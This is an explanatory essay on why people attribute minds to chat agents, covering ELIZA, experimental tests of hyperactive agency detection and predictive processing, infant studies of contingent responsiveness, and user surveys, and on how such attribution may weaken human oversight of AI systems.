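# Why people attribute minds to conversational AI, and how this affects human oversight

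## The question, and the argument in six steps

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Historians usually count it as the first chatbot. Some of its users felt that it had understood them, although it had no means of understanding anything. People now similarly attribute thoughts, intentions and sometimes feelings to chat agents, which are AI systems used through conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Attributing human characteristics to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism. It becomes a safety question when the people who do it also have to catch the system's mistakes.

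### How ELIZA worked, and how people took it

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA's method in enough detail that a patient reader could carry it out by hand. The program scanned the user's sentence for ranked keywords and first tried the rules for the highest-ranking one it found. Each rule had a template that split the sentence into parts and a pattern for building a reply from some of them. For example, to process "It seems that you hate me", the template looks for any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me", which gives four parts. The pattern discards the first part and puts the third, "hate", into a stock phrase, so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". The program would handle any other words in the third part the same way, even nonsense. When it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had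 typed earlier.

The keywords and rules made up a script, which a user could edit or replace. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), working from Weizenbaum's papers at MIT, count at least five versions of ELIZA and several scripts, including one for teaching mathematics. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly hands the patient's remarks back as questions. Weizenbaum picked this setting because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum thought that the patient, having supplied this purpose, would go on to credit the other party with background knowledge, insight and an ability to reason.

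Readers of a transcript do the same. Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, in which a user talks about her boyfriend and her parents, seems coherent throughout. Yet every reply except the last responds only to the line just before it (Weizenbaum, 1967, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*), so the reader supplies the rest of the continuity.

The evidence on how users reacted is famous but thin. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but did not say how many, or what he had told them. The following year he added the story of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the illusion worked. It may have been, but someone typing about private troubles might well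 want her employer out of the room whatever she thinks of the machine. Weizenbaum also told new users of DOCTOR to imagine a problem and pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of the apparent belief may have been people following instructions. Berry and Ciston (2024) found earlier drafts of the sample conversation in the archive, with different wording, and think Weizenbaum probably assembled it from more than one session.

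This reaction became known as the ELIZA effect, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined in 1995 as the tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted. The definition includes the judgment that the reader has gone too far. That judgment was easy to make with ELIZA, because anyone could look at the script.

By 1976 Weizenbaum was describing these users' mistake as "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a phrase that Berry and Ciston quote from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) takes a milder view. People constantly interpret what they hear, because they could not hold a conversation otherwise, and they usually correct their misinterpretations without much trouble. Weizenbaum's own 1966 account is closer to this view than to his later one. He wrote then that a speaker will make excuses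 for a conversational partner's odd replies until the excuses become too elaborate, and will then decide that the partner was not so smart after all. The difference matters in practice because a deluded user would keep believing despite the evidence, whereas a user who has merely misread the program should recover after seeing it fail often enough.

Shrager also argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret machines, and never meant it as a chatbot. The 1966 paper sketches such experiments, though Weizenbaum never ran them. In one, he would have told subjects that they were typing to a machine and then looked at what the conversation led them to believe about it.

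Weizenbaum's warning in *ELIZA* was mainly about decisions based on computer output, rather than therapy. He observed that people were increasingly making important decisions this way, and that whoever was responsible for such a decision had to keep judging whether the output was credible, much as a person typing to ELIZA did. The program had shown "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and he saw a danger that an illusion of sound judgement might come with it.

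### Chat agents in late 2026

The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin says in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* that comparing a modern chatbot with ELIZA is like comparing a 747 with the Wright brothers' plane. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about fifty keywords, and ELIZA's replies soon stopped making sense when a user stepped out of the patient's role. A chat agent of late 2026 runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, and can hold a conversation on almost any subject. It also carries out long tasks. If a user asks for a working piece of software, the agent will plan the steps, run other programs, test its work and return a result. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call such a system an agentic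 tool because it pursues goals with some autonomy, while people set its objectives and limits.

This changes Weizenbaum's problem in three ways. Someone who credited ELIZA with understanding was wrong, but someone who says that a chat agent planned a piece of work may be describing it fairly, so it is harder to say where over-attribution begins. (Over-attribution means attributing a capacity that the system lacks, or more of it than the evidence warrants.) Weizenbaum also believed that a program's magic crumbles once somebody explains its workings in plain language, but a large language model has no short script to read, and nobody can explain its workings in a few pages. Finally, the person who has to judge credibility often sees only the end of a long piece of work.

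### Why the study of religion bears on machines

The cognitive science of religion studies the mental processes that produce and sustain religious ideas and practices. Researchers ask, for example, why people in so many cultures believe in spirits and an afterlife, or why they repeat some rituals and perform others only once. As Greenway and Barrett describe in *Theology and the Cognitive Science of Religion*, they take one recurrent belief or practice at a time and try to explain it by habits of thought that people everywhere share, rather than looking for a theory of religion as a whole.

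Two of these habits matter for chat agents. The first is agency detection, which means perceiving or inferring the presence of an agent, something that starts its own actions and pursues goals. Some researchers suppose that evolution has tuned it to err on the side of seeing agents, an idea known as the hyperactive agency detection device (HADD). The second is theory of mind, the ability to reason about what somebody else believes, wants or feels. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argues that the readiness to see human-like minds behind natural events is the core of religion. People show the same readiness outside religion, and Greenway and Barrett mention the computer that freezes at a bad moment and seems guilty of sabotage.

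Researchers in both fields ask why people attribute minds to things whose minds they cannot observe. Believers cannot inspect the mind of a god, and users cannot inspect the mind of a chat agent, if it has one, so both rely on indirect signs. Cognitive scientists of religion have proposed and tested explanations for decades, and have had to do so without deciding whether gods exist. The same approach is useful for chat agents, because an explanation of why users believe that a chat agent has feelings could be correct whether or not the belief is true.

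The parallel is imperfect. Someone who hears a twig snap in the forest has to decide whether anyone is there, whereas someone typing to a chat agent knows that something is there, because it answers, and has to decide what sort of thing it is. Findings about how people detect hidden agents may therefore apply less well to chat agents than findings about how people reason about a mind once they have assumed one.

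*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) explicitly links seeing a mind in a chatbot to trusting its output. Reinecke and colleagues begin with Weizenbaum's warning and explain the illusion by hyperactive agency detection. The tendency that once led people to suspect a lion behind rustling leaves now leads them to perceive an agent behind a chatbot's text. They argue that language strengthens the impression because people ordinarily take communication as a sign of a mind. They are concerned about students, because chatbots sometimes produce false statements, including references to publications that do not exist. They expect students who see a chatbot as more human-like to trust its output more, whether it is right or wrong. This is a fairly complete hypothesis, covering the steps from an evolved tendency to a student's mistake, and they word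 it cautiously, using "expect" and "likely". They collected no data of their own, and reason instead from studies of voice assistants and self-driving cars and one experiment on a simulated chatbot.

### What an overseer has to do

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct or override it. The overseer may be an engineer reviewing code an agent wrote, a doctor reading a diagnosis an AI system suggested, or anyone deciding whether to take a chat agent's advice.

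An overseer has to judge when to trust the system. The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Researchers measure it by comparing people's trust, or what they do with the output, with the system's record. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, or accepting wrong output, and too little leads to under-reliance, or rejecting correct output. An overseer also has to notice errors, which takes attention and often some knowledge of the subject. When something is wrong, the overseer has to override the system by rejecting its recommendation, stopping what it is doing or switching it off.

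A person can do one of these and fail at another. A manager may distrust an agent's report and still miss the false figure in it. An engineer may recognize that a code change is a bad idea and approve it anyway.

Weizenbaum's 1967 paper describes a small case in which a user caught and corrected a program's wrong assumption. The program was running a new script Weizenbaum had written for calculations. A user who had typed in the formulas for the area of a circle and of a sphere asked for the area of a ball. The program printed that it was assuming a ball was a circle and asked whether to go on. The user typed "no". It then suggested "sphere", the user agreed, and it gave the right answer. Weizenbaum designed this script to reveal misunderstandings because DOCTOR kept its conversations going by hiding them. Someone overseeing a long task cannot count on being shown a wrong assumption and asked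 to confirm it.

### The argument

The worry that people who attribute a mind to a chat agent will oversee it badly comes down to six premises:

1. People are disposed to treat responsive things as agents.
2. Chat agents supply the cues that set off this disposition.
3. Users therefore attribute more mind to chat agents than is warranted.
4. This raises their trust independently of how accurate the agent is.
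5. Misplaced trust makes users miss errors.
6. It also makes them reluctant to override the agent.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The disposition in premise 1 might be real but much weaker than the theory of religion requires, or it might appear only when people already expect to meet an agent. Premise 2 would be doubtful if the most important cues were a face and a moving body, which a text window lacks.

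Premise 3 depends on what counts as warranted and on what users mean by what they say. Someone who says that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen may only be using a convenient way to predict its next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and Freire and colleagues note that people can do it without committing to a view about what the program really is.

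The word "independently" matters in premise 4 because the extra trust may be deserved if the agents that seem most like someone are also the most accurate. Premise 5 holds only if trust leads to reliance, meaning that users act on the output, but plenty of people say they trust a colleague and still check the figures. Premise 6 could even be backwards. A user might hesitate to overrule an agent that seems to know better, or feel rude doing so, but might also be more willing to argue with it, the way people argue with colleagues but not with calculators.

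Premises 5 and 6 both depend on premise 4 but not on each other, so users could miss errors yet still be willing to overrule an agent when they notice one. The number of premises also weakens the argument. If a reader gives each of the first five premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

That figure is the chance that this particular explanation is right, not the chance that users miss errors, which may be a good deal higher. People can follow an automated system's output instead of checking it, a tendency called automation bias, without attributing a mind to the system. Someone might accept a chat agent's wrong answer because the agent seemed wise, or because checking would take an hour. The mistake is the same, but making the agent seem less human could only help in the first case.

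## Do people over-detect agents?

According to premise 1, people are disposed to treat responsive things as agents. The best-known argument for this is evolutionary. Among predators and enemies, early humans who took every odd noise for an agent supposedly left more descendants than those who waited to be sure. Psychologists have tested this idea many times, and the results have mostly failed to support it. People do report agents that are not there, but mostly when they have some reason to expect them. Otherwise they are, if anything, inclined to think that nobody is there.

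### Guthrie's bet and Barrett's device

Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980 that religion grows out of a habit of perception. He argues that everything people see and hear is ambiguous, so they have to guess what it is, and they guess whatever would matter most if it were true. "Perception is betting", as he puts it (quoted in Andersen 2019, *Predictive coding in agency detection*). A walker in the woods, for example, is safer mistaking a stick for a snake than making the opposite mistake. Nothing matters to people as much as other people, so they try a human explanation first. This explanation often seems to fit because humans can cause so many kinds of events, and so people attribute thunder to somebody's anger.

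In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett attributed this general habit to a specific mechanism, the hypersensitive agency detection device (HADD). It reacts to agents of every kind, including animals, and needs very little evidence. The device only registers that an agent is present. People then use theory of mind to infer the agent's beliefs and desires, as Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) explain in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*. Barrett thought the device might become more active when people are hunting or suspect that something is hunting them.

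Guthrie thinks this kind of error explains religion in general. Barrett and Jonathan Lanman later made a smaller claim. They accepted that people dismiss most of their false alarms, but argued that the rest strengthen beliefs people already hold. Someone who hears footsteps in an empty house will think of a ghost only if she grew up with ghost stories.

*Belief as explanation* (Willard and Russell-Wilks, 2025) argues that two familiar observations that seem to support both theories do not show over-detection. The first comes from 1944, when the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly everyone described it as a drama of anger or jealousy. Heider and Simmel deliberately made the shapes move the way agents do, and later researchers found that the impression weakens or disappears when they remove any one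 of the cues. The viewers were describing the story they thought the film-makers wanted to tell, and did not believe that a triangle was in love. The second observation is that people see faces in clouds, but they correct the mistake in about a quarter of a second and do not conclude that the cloud is alive. The two observations do show that people recognize agents quickly when the right cues are there, but nobody disputes this, and even infants can do it.

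### The arithmetic of false alarms

Error management theory is the usual explanation for why evolution would favour a mechanism that is so often wrong. If one kind of mistake does far more harm than another, the best policy is to make many minor mistakes to avoid a few serious ones.

Suppose someone hears a rustle, and the probability that it comes from a predator is p. Running away from nothing wastes some effort, which we can call C_false. Staying put when there is a predator costs C_miss. If the correct choices cost nothing, running has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Running is therefore better when

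(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the threshold for running is a 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, chance of a predator. Suppose one rustle in fifty is a predator. Over fifty rustles, someone who always runs has 49 false alarms, for a total harm of 49, while someone who never runs has one miss, for a harm of 99. Always running is the better policy even though it is wrong 98% of the time.

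The algebra is correct, but it covers only how people should act. A runner can follow the rule while knowing that the odds are 49 to 1 against a predator, just as people buy fire insurance without believing that their house is about to burn down. HADD requires the further assumption that evolution made people cautious by distorting what they perceive or believe, when it could have made them jumpy without changing their estimates. A theory of religion needs this assumption because jumping at a noise does not make anyone believe in spirits.

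Distorted estimates would also cause problems in other situations. Hunting large animals in groups takes precise coordination, and Andersen asks how people with such an easily triggered detector could have stayed accurate enough to do it. The theories don't explain this, because apart from Guthrie's they hardly specify how the detector works.

### Telling a biased observer from a poor one

Anyone who sees badly will report some agents that are absent and miss others that are present, so counting false reports alone can't show whether people over-detect agents. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate poor perception from a bias toward reporting agents.

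In a typical experiment, half of the displays contain an agent, and the participant answers yes or no to each one. A "yes" is a hit if the agent is there and a false alarm if it is not. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the participant tells the two kinds of display apart. Response bias, written c, measures how readily the participant answers "yes" regardless of what is on the screen:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

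c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower rates become negative. A negative c means people lean towards answering "yes", and a positive c means they lean towards "no".

Suppose Anna spots 80% of the agents but also reports an agent in 40% of the empty displays, while Ben spots 60% and reports an agent in 20% of the empty displays. They are equally good at the task, since each is right 70% of the time and has a d′ of about 1.1. But Anna's c is about −0.3 and Ben's is about +0.3, so Anna over-detects agents and Ben under-detects them. If HADD exists, most people should be like Anna, and more so when the display is unclear or when they are afraid.

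### Does fear make people see agents?

Maij and colleagues ran six experiments with 233 people, most of them students in Amsterdam. In four, participants watched moving dots for two seconds and said whether twelve of them traced the joints of a walking person. Each display also contained 48 to 192 distracting dots, and in half of the displays the researchers had scrambled the twelve dots so that they didn't form a person. To create a feeling of threat, the researchers showed pictures of snakes and guns before each display, or played unsettling orchestral music by Krzysztof Penderecki throughout. In another experiment, participants in virtual-reality headsets listened for a voice in white noise while exploring either a dark basement or a desert.

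Threat did not significantly increase the bias towards reporting agents in any of the five experiments. Participants leaned towards "no" in all of them, like Ben. The basement frightened them more than the desert, with average anxiety of 2.8 against 1.8 on a five-point scale, yet if anything they reported more voices in the desert. Louder white noise also made them more inclined to answer "no", although HADD is supposed to become more active when the evidence is unclear.

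Across all six experiments, participants still reported an agent or an intention in 26.1% of the trials that had none. But a positive c means that they missed real agents at an even higher rate, so they were making errors in both directions on a hard task. Maij and colleagues take the false alarms to show that people detect agents easily, but the false alarms look like good evidence for over-detection only when the misses are left out.

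The remaining experiment, unlike the others, found a small bias towards seeing intention (c was slightly negative). Participants watched moving shapes, as in Heider and Simmel's film, and judged whether the movement was intentional. They saw intention in 55% of the clips in which the shapes moved at random, but in only 10% of those in which the shapes bounced mechanically off each other and the walls. Maij and colleagues warn against making much of the bias, since it was close to zero and threat did not increase it. The result is still interesting because participants had to interpret something they could plainly see, which is closer to what a user of a chat agent does.

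The experiments have some weaknesses. The threats had nothing to do with the agents, and a picture of a snake gives nobody a reason to fear a walking figure made of dots. One set of threatening pictures did not make people more anxious than the comparison pictures, which showed things like dirty toilets and cockroaches. Mistakes also had no consequences for the participants, whereas error management theory is about situations where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. But adding penalties would create a new problem, because any sensible person who was fined heavily for every agent they missed would answer "yes" more often, whether or not they had a HADD.

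Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, addressed the first weakness by making the agents themselves the threat. They told one group that hostile beings lived in a foggy virtual forest, and told the other that the beings were neutral. They then sent people into the forest, which was empty, for five minutes and asked them to press a button whenever they felt they had detected a being. The final sample was 199 people.

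Those who expected hostile beings pressed the button 4.89 times on average, and the others 3.08 times. The difference just missed the usual .05 standard for statistical significance (p = .060). The researchers also ran a test that could not rule out an effect large enough to be interesting, though summaries often report that threat had no effect. More anxious participants pressed more often (a correlation of 0.24), and two earlier sets of experiments by other researchers found that threat increases false detections. So fear may well have some effect, but these experiments don't establish how large it is.

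About 65% of the participants pressed the button at least once in a forest with nobody in it. Some had mistaken their own avatar's footsteps for somebody else's. However, the researchers had told all the participants that the forest was inhabited. Tratner, who ran an earlier virtual-reality study with a similarly spooky setting, told PsyPost (2020) that asking people to look out for agents may have prompted some of the false detections.

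### What people expect to find

For Andersen, this supposed flaw in the experiments is the explanation. His theory applies predictive processing, an account of the brain as constantly guessing what is causing its sensory input and revising its guesses when they turn out wrong. The guesses roughly follow Bayes' rule:

P(agent | evidence) = P(evidence | agent) × P(agent) / P(evidence)

P(agent) is the prior, how probable an agent seemed before the evidence. P(evidence | agent) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence would be if an agent were there. P(evidence) is how probable the evidence is overall, with or without an agent. The result is the posterior, the probability of an agent given the evidence.

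Suppose a walker in a forest comes across a tree stump about as tall as a person. In clear weather it looks very much like a stump. Say the chance of seeing something like this is 90% if nobody is there and 2% if somebody is, perhaps standing very still in a brown coat. In fog the walker sees only a dim upright shape. Say the chance of seeing that is 40% if nobody is there and 60% if somebody is, so the shape is only weak evidence of a person. The table shows how likely it should seem that somebody is there, both to a walker who expected nobody and to one who expected company.

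| Prior probability of a person | After seeing the stump in clear weather | After seeing the shape in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 7% |
| 80% | 8% | 86% |

Only the walker who expects company and is also in fog ends up believing that the stump is a person. Clear weather gives her enough evidence to correct even a strong expectation, while fog leaves her with roughly her original belief. She can also have reason to be cautious without believing that someone is there. The walker at 7% thinks that nobody is there, but she is well above the 1% threshold under the earlier assumptions about how bad each kind of mistake would be, so she should still keep her distance.

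This account does not treat agents as a special case. Andersen gives the example of a person whose shoe bumps into something in the dark, who will think it is a snake if they are in a snake pit and a stone if they are in a quarry. People should therefore make false detections of anything they strongly expect. To test this, Andersen suggests asking participants in a misty virtual world to look out for tumbleweed. If they report more tumbleweed in mist than in clear air, the same pattern with agents can be explained without a special mechanism for detecting agents.

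*Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection* (Szymanek, Homan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Andersen and three colleagues tested the role of expectation in another empty virtual forest. They told one group that there was a 95% chance of detecting at least one being in the forest, and the other group that the chance was 5%. Everyone explored the forest in both clear weather and thick mist. High expectations and mist each led to more false detections, but expectations had a much larger effect. Supporters of HADD would also predict more detections in mist, so that result does not favour either theory. It is harder to explain with an automatic alarm why a single sentence of instructions had such a large effect.

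Counting button presses in an empty forest cannot separate sensitivity from bias, because there are no real agents to detect or miss. Szymanek, Homan and colleagues therefore used a task with real signals. They blindfolded participants (119 in the valid sample) and asked them to listen for voices in recordings. Half of the recordings contained a voice, but the researchers told one group to expect voices in 75% and the other in 25%. As predicted, participants' expectations shifted their answers, and the shift was larger when white noise covered the recordings.

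*I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026) used the same false percentages with the walking figure made of dots. Its 74 participants each judged 160 displays, half of which showed a walker. Those who expected more walkers answered "yes" more readily, and the gap between the groups was widest when the display was noisiest. Expecting more walkers led people to report some that were absent, while expecting fewer led people to miss some that were present. A device built to prevent misses should have protected people from the second mistake.

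But it is not clear that these people saw anything different. Someone who can't make out anything in a noisy display, but has heard that 75% of displays contain a walker, will do best to answer "yes". Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol acknowledge that such guessing could explain part of their result. They also checked whether participants were trying to please the experimenters. The 26 who had guessed the purpose of the study by the halfway point showed almost no effect and the others showed a strong one, which is the opposite of what that explanation would predict.

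In the same study, people leaned further towards "no" as the noise increased, whatever they expected. This directly contradicts HADD. It also does not fit the simplest Bayesian account, under which people who expect a walker 75% of the time should lean further towards "yes" as the evidence gets worse. Perhaps participants took the question to be whether they had found a walker, and answered "no" whenever they had not. If so, the lean towards "no" in laboratory tasks reflects both how people answer questions and how they perceive agents.

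Experiments with helmets suggest that expectation can also produce a strong feeling that somebody is present. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that a helmet producing weak magnetic fields could give 80% of people the sense of a presence nearby. A Swedish team borrowed the equipment and ran a trial in which neither the participants nor the experimenters knew whether the helmet was on. Turning it on made no difference, but more suggestible people reported more unusual experiences whether it was on or off. Andersen and other researchers in Denmark later blocked most of what people could see and hear and told them that a helmet would make them feel a presence. Some reported feeling one, although the helmet did nothing.

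### The verdict on HADD, and a defence of it

If false alarms gave rise to belief in spirits, believers should have more of them. *Paranormal believers are more prone to illusory agency detection than skeptics* (van Elk, 2013) used the dot-walker task and found that believers in the paranormal more often reported a walker when none was there. They were also worse at telling displays with a walker from those without one. Other studies, including the one in the foggy forest and the 2026 study with the dot walkers, have found no link between supernatural beliefs and false detections. However, their samples were often not very religious, which makes a link harder to find. Even where a link exists, the beliefs may cause the false detections, because people who believe in ghosts expect to meet them, and experiments show that expecting an agent can lead people to detect one that isn't there.

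A more basic difficulty is that most religious people have never seen or heard a god, and gods often have no body that anyone could see. Andersen points out that the best predictors of religious belief are factors like upbringing and attendance at rituals. Willard and Russell-Wilks conclude that HADD has had "no supportive empirical evidence in almost 30 years", although researchers still routinely cite it. They prefer to explain gods as the minds people infer when they badly want an explanation and have no better one. The Skeptic's *HADD its day* also criticises researchers for treating HADD almost as established fact. Its writer looked for a link between sensitivity to agents and religious belief during a PhD and found none, and reports that Willard and the psychologist Will Gervais also found none as postgraduates.

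"No supportive evidence" is a little too strong. The study of paranormal believers is some evidence, and so are the experiments in which threat increased false detections. But Willard and Russell-Wilks are right that there is no support for the central claim, that people have a standing bias towards seeing agents when the evidence is unclear. The experiments that measured this bias directly mostly found a bias towards not seeing agents.

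Andrew Ross Atkinson defended HADD in 2024. As Willard and Russell-Wilks summarize his argument, critics have confused using HADD to explain how religion first arose with using it to explain how existing religious beliefs persist, and evidence against one explanation need not count against the other. Atkinson thinks that error management theory supports both explanations, and that HADD is compatible with predictive processing. Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that researchers know the difference well and turned to the persistence of belief to rescue the theory, after failing to find the bias that both explanations require.

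Atkinson has a point about origins. Experiments on students who already know about gods and ghosts cannot show how anyone first came to imagine one, and a very rare mistake might have been enough. But if people dismiss nearly all their false alarms, the bias alone does not explain why they occasionally interpret one as a spirit and tell others about it.

He may also be right that the two theories are compatible. Evolution could have given people a high prior for agents, and a brain following Bayes' rule would then behave much as if it had a HADD. Ordinary experience could also produce this prior, since people spend their lives around other people and animals. Andersen proposed testing whether such a prior changes with evidence by sending people into the same empty forest repeatedly. If their tendency to detect agents is fixed, they should keep reporting agents at about the same rate. If they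 are learning, their reports should fall towards zero, though more slowly in mist. The result would also bear on whether experience with a chat agent could correct a first impression of it.

### What carries over to chat agents

Writing on AI also uses HADD. Reinecke and colleagues, for example, start from it to explain why students might trust chatbots. An argument based on HADD assumes a mechanism that researchers have looked for and mostly failed to find.

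Even with better evidence, HADD would apply poorly to chat agents, because their users already know that something is there. The experiments also do not test whether people treat *responsive* things as agents, because neither the dots nor anything in the virtual forests responded to the participants. They are evidence against a general tendency to see agents everywhere, but the disposition in premise 1 is narrower and could be real even if HADD is not.

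The work on expectation is more useful, with some caution. What people have heard about a chat agent may affect how much of a mind they see in it, just as a stated percentage affected how many walkers they reported. The effect was strongest when people could hardly see the display. Text that is easy to read still leaves room for expectation, because the evidence about what lies behind it can be unclear.

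Bayes' rule also suggests a simpler reason for seeing a mind in a chat agent. A fluent, fitting reply is strong evidence of a mind if mindless things almost never produce one, and until recently they almost never did. *LLMorphism* (2026) similarly attributes the impression to a rule of thumb that people learned when nearly all such language came from other people. On this view, users can see a mind in a chat agent without a general tendency to over-detect agents, because they are relying on an inference that used to be reliable.

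## What makes a chat agent seem like someone

According to premise 2, chat agents supply the cues that trigger people's disposition to treat responsive things as agents. People might see someone in a chat agent because it answers them, because they want to explain what it does, or because they want company. None of these explanations requires an oversensitive detector of agents, which experiments have mostly failed to find. All three could be true at once, but they predict different things about which users will be most affected and whether learning how the agent works will change how they see it.

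### It answers back

Contingent responsiveness means reacting to what another party does, at the right time and in a fitting way. Babies notice it very early. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an experiment in which the psychologist John S. Watson hung a toy above the cribs of two-month-olds that reacted when they moved their heads. The babies began to move their heads more, and they smiled and cooed at the toy. Babies whose toy moved regardless of what they did showed no such reaction.

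A baby might smile just because it is fun to make a toy move. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, used a stricter test with 12-month-olds. They built a furry brown object about the size of a dog, with no distinct body parts, and showed it to some infants with eyes, a nose and ears and to others without a face. For some infants, it beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved, while for the rest it beeped and flashed just as often, but on a schedule copied from another infant's session. After a minute, the object beeped and turned 45 degrees to one side, and the researchers recorded which way the infant looked. People follow someone's gaze because they suppose the person is looking at something, and an infant who follows the "gaze" of a faceless object may be supposing the same.

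| What the infant faced | Looks in the direction it turned, minus looks the other way (average) |
|---|---|
| A person who responded | 1.62 |
| An object with a face that responded | 1.54 |
| An object without a face that responded | 1.35 |
| An object with a face that did not respond | 1.18 |
| An object that had no face and did not respond | −0.46 |

The last score was not significantly different from zero. Infants followed the object about as readily as they followed a person, as long as it had a face or responded to them, and having both made little difference. This removes one worry about premise 2, that people might need to see a face to treat something as an agent. But the infants still saw a solid object turn, and a text window has no such object.

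Johnson and colleagues accept that their results do not settle whether infants attribute a mind to the objects they follow. The infants ignored one object that turned in the same way as the others, so they weren't just copying any movement. But they might have learned that responsive things tend to turn towards interesting events, without supposing anything about what those things see or want. In a related study, adults who watched the same object talked about its mind, but only when it had a face or responded. One said, "Maybe it wanted me to talk to it."

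### When a response is not enough

Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, found a limit to this effect. Infants aged 12 to 13 months watched a man interact with a similar faceless object for a minute. In one condition he smiled and chatted to it, and it beeped back whenever he paused. In another he playfully clapped his hands at it, and in two others he clapped two wooden sticks together with a blank expression. The object beeped in the same pattern in every condition, and its beeps followed his actions equally closely.

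Infants who had watched the conversation later followed the object's turns. Those who had watched the hand-clapping also did, but this result disappeared under two other common ways of scoring their gaze. Those who had watched the sticks did not, even when the man had stared at the object throughout.

Adults showed a similar pattern. In their version, a bright green lump replaced the furry object, and 89 people described what it had done. Of the 19 who had seen the conversation, 11 used words like "looking" or "wanting", compared with 2 of the 17 who had seen the sticks. When the man chatted to the lump and it stayed silent, 6 of 20 people used such words. His friendliness doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, though the difference between 11 of 19 and 6 of 20 only just reached statistical significance. People seem to need both a response and an exchange they recognize as social before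 they describe an object this way.

This limit applies to exchanges that people watch. When infants take part themselves, almost any kind of response seems to work. Beier and Carey report that other researchers got infants to follow an animated shape on a screen by making it respond to the infants' gaze or kicking. Chat agent users are taking part in an exchange, and that exchange is a conversation, so the limit hardly weakens premise 2 for them.

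This difference may matter more for overseers. An engineer who reads a log of an agent running programs and reacting to error messages is watching something more like the man with the sticks. The agent might then seem less like someone than if the engineer had chatted with it. This is a long extrapolation from an experiment with a green lump, but it would be easy to test.

### How strong the evidence is

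A rustle in the leaves is weak evidence that anyone is there, whereas a fitting answer to a question is strong evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the difference. In terms of odds, it becomes

odds of a mind after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | mind) / P(evidence | no mind).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence points to a mind. For the walker who saw a dim shape in the fog, the ratio was 60% / 40%, or 1.5, so the shape barely changed what she believed.

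Suppose someone in 1990 sees words on a screen and thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a mind is producing them. She types a question about her marriage and gets a sensible reply. If minds are a thousand times as likely as mindless programs to produce such a reply, the odds rise to 1,000 to 19, or a probability of about 98%. Suppose instead that mindless programs have become common and produce such replies half as often as minds do. The same reply then raises the odds only to 2 to 19, or a probability of about 10%.

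A user who still relied on the ratio from 1990 would attribute too much of a mind to a chat agent. The calculation assumes that chat agents have no minds, so anyone who doubts this would have to choose different numbers.

### What users say they notice

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, asked users what makes a chatbot seem human. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting in their own language with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on everyday topics like food. The participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human. Even so, almost 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike.

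Participants then described in their own words what had made them feel they were or were not talking to a human. Three of the researchers drew up a list of themes from a sample of the answers, and a language model used the list to code all the answers.

| What people mentioned | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| How the conversation flowed | 32.1% |
| Whether it understood their perspective | 24.4% |
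| How fast it responded | 22.5% |
| Whether it seemed authentic | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | Under 0.5% |

The three most common themes are close to the definition of contingent responsiveness, which is giving fitting replies at the right time. But the percentages combine favourable and unfavourable remarks. For example, the 22.5% would include someone who thought the chatbot answered too quickly to be a person. The table therefore shows what people paid attention to when they judged the chatbot, which is not always what made it seem human. People may also be unaware of some of what influences them.

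Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that participants rarely mentioned "consciousness" and concluded that people anthropomorphize chatbots because of how the chatbots write and respond, not because of an illusion of sentience. The rarity of this answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had asked what gave people the impression of a human, and nobody can observe consciousness in a chat window. People might infer it from the flow of a conversation, but they would be unlikely to list it as a clue. When asked directly, 75% of the same participants rated the chatbot as conscious, though the researchers suspect that the question itself may have suggested the idea.

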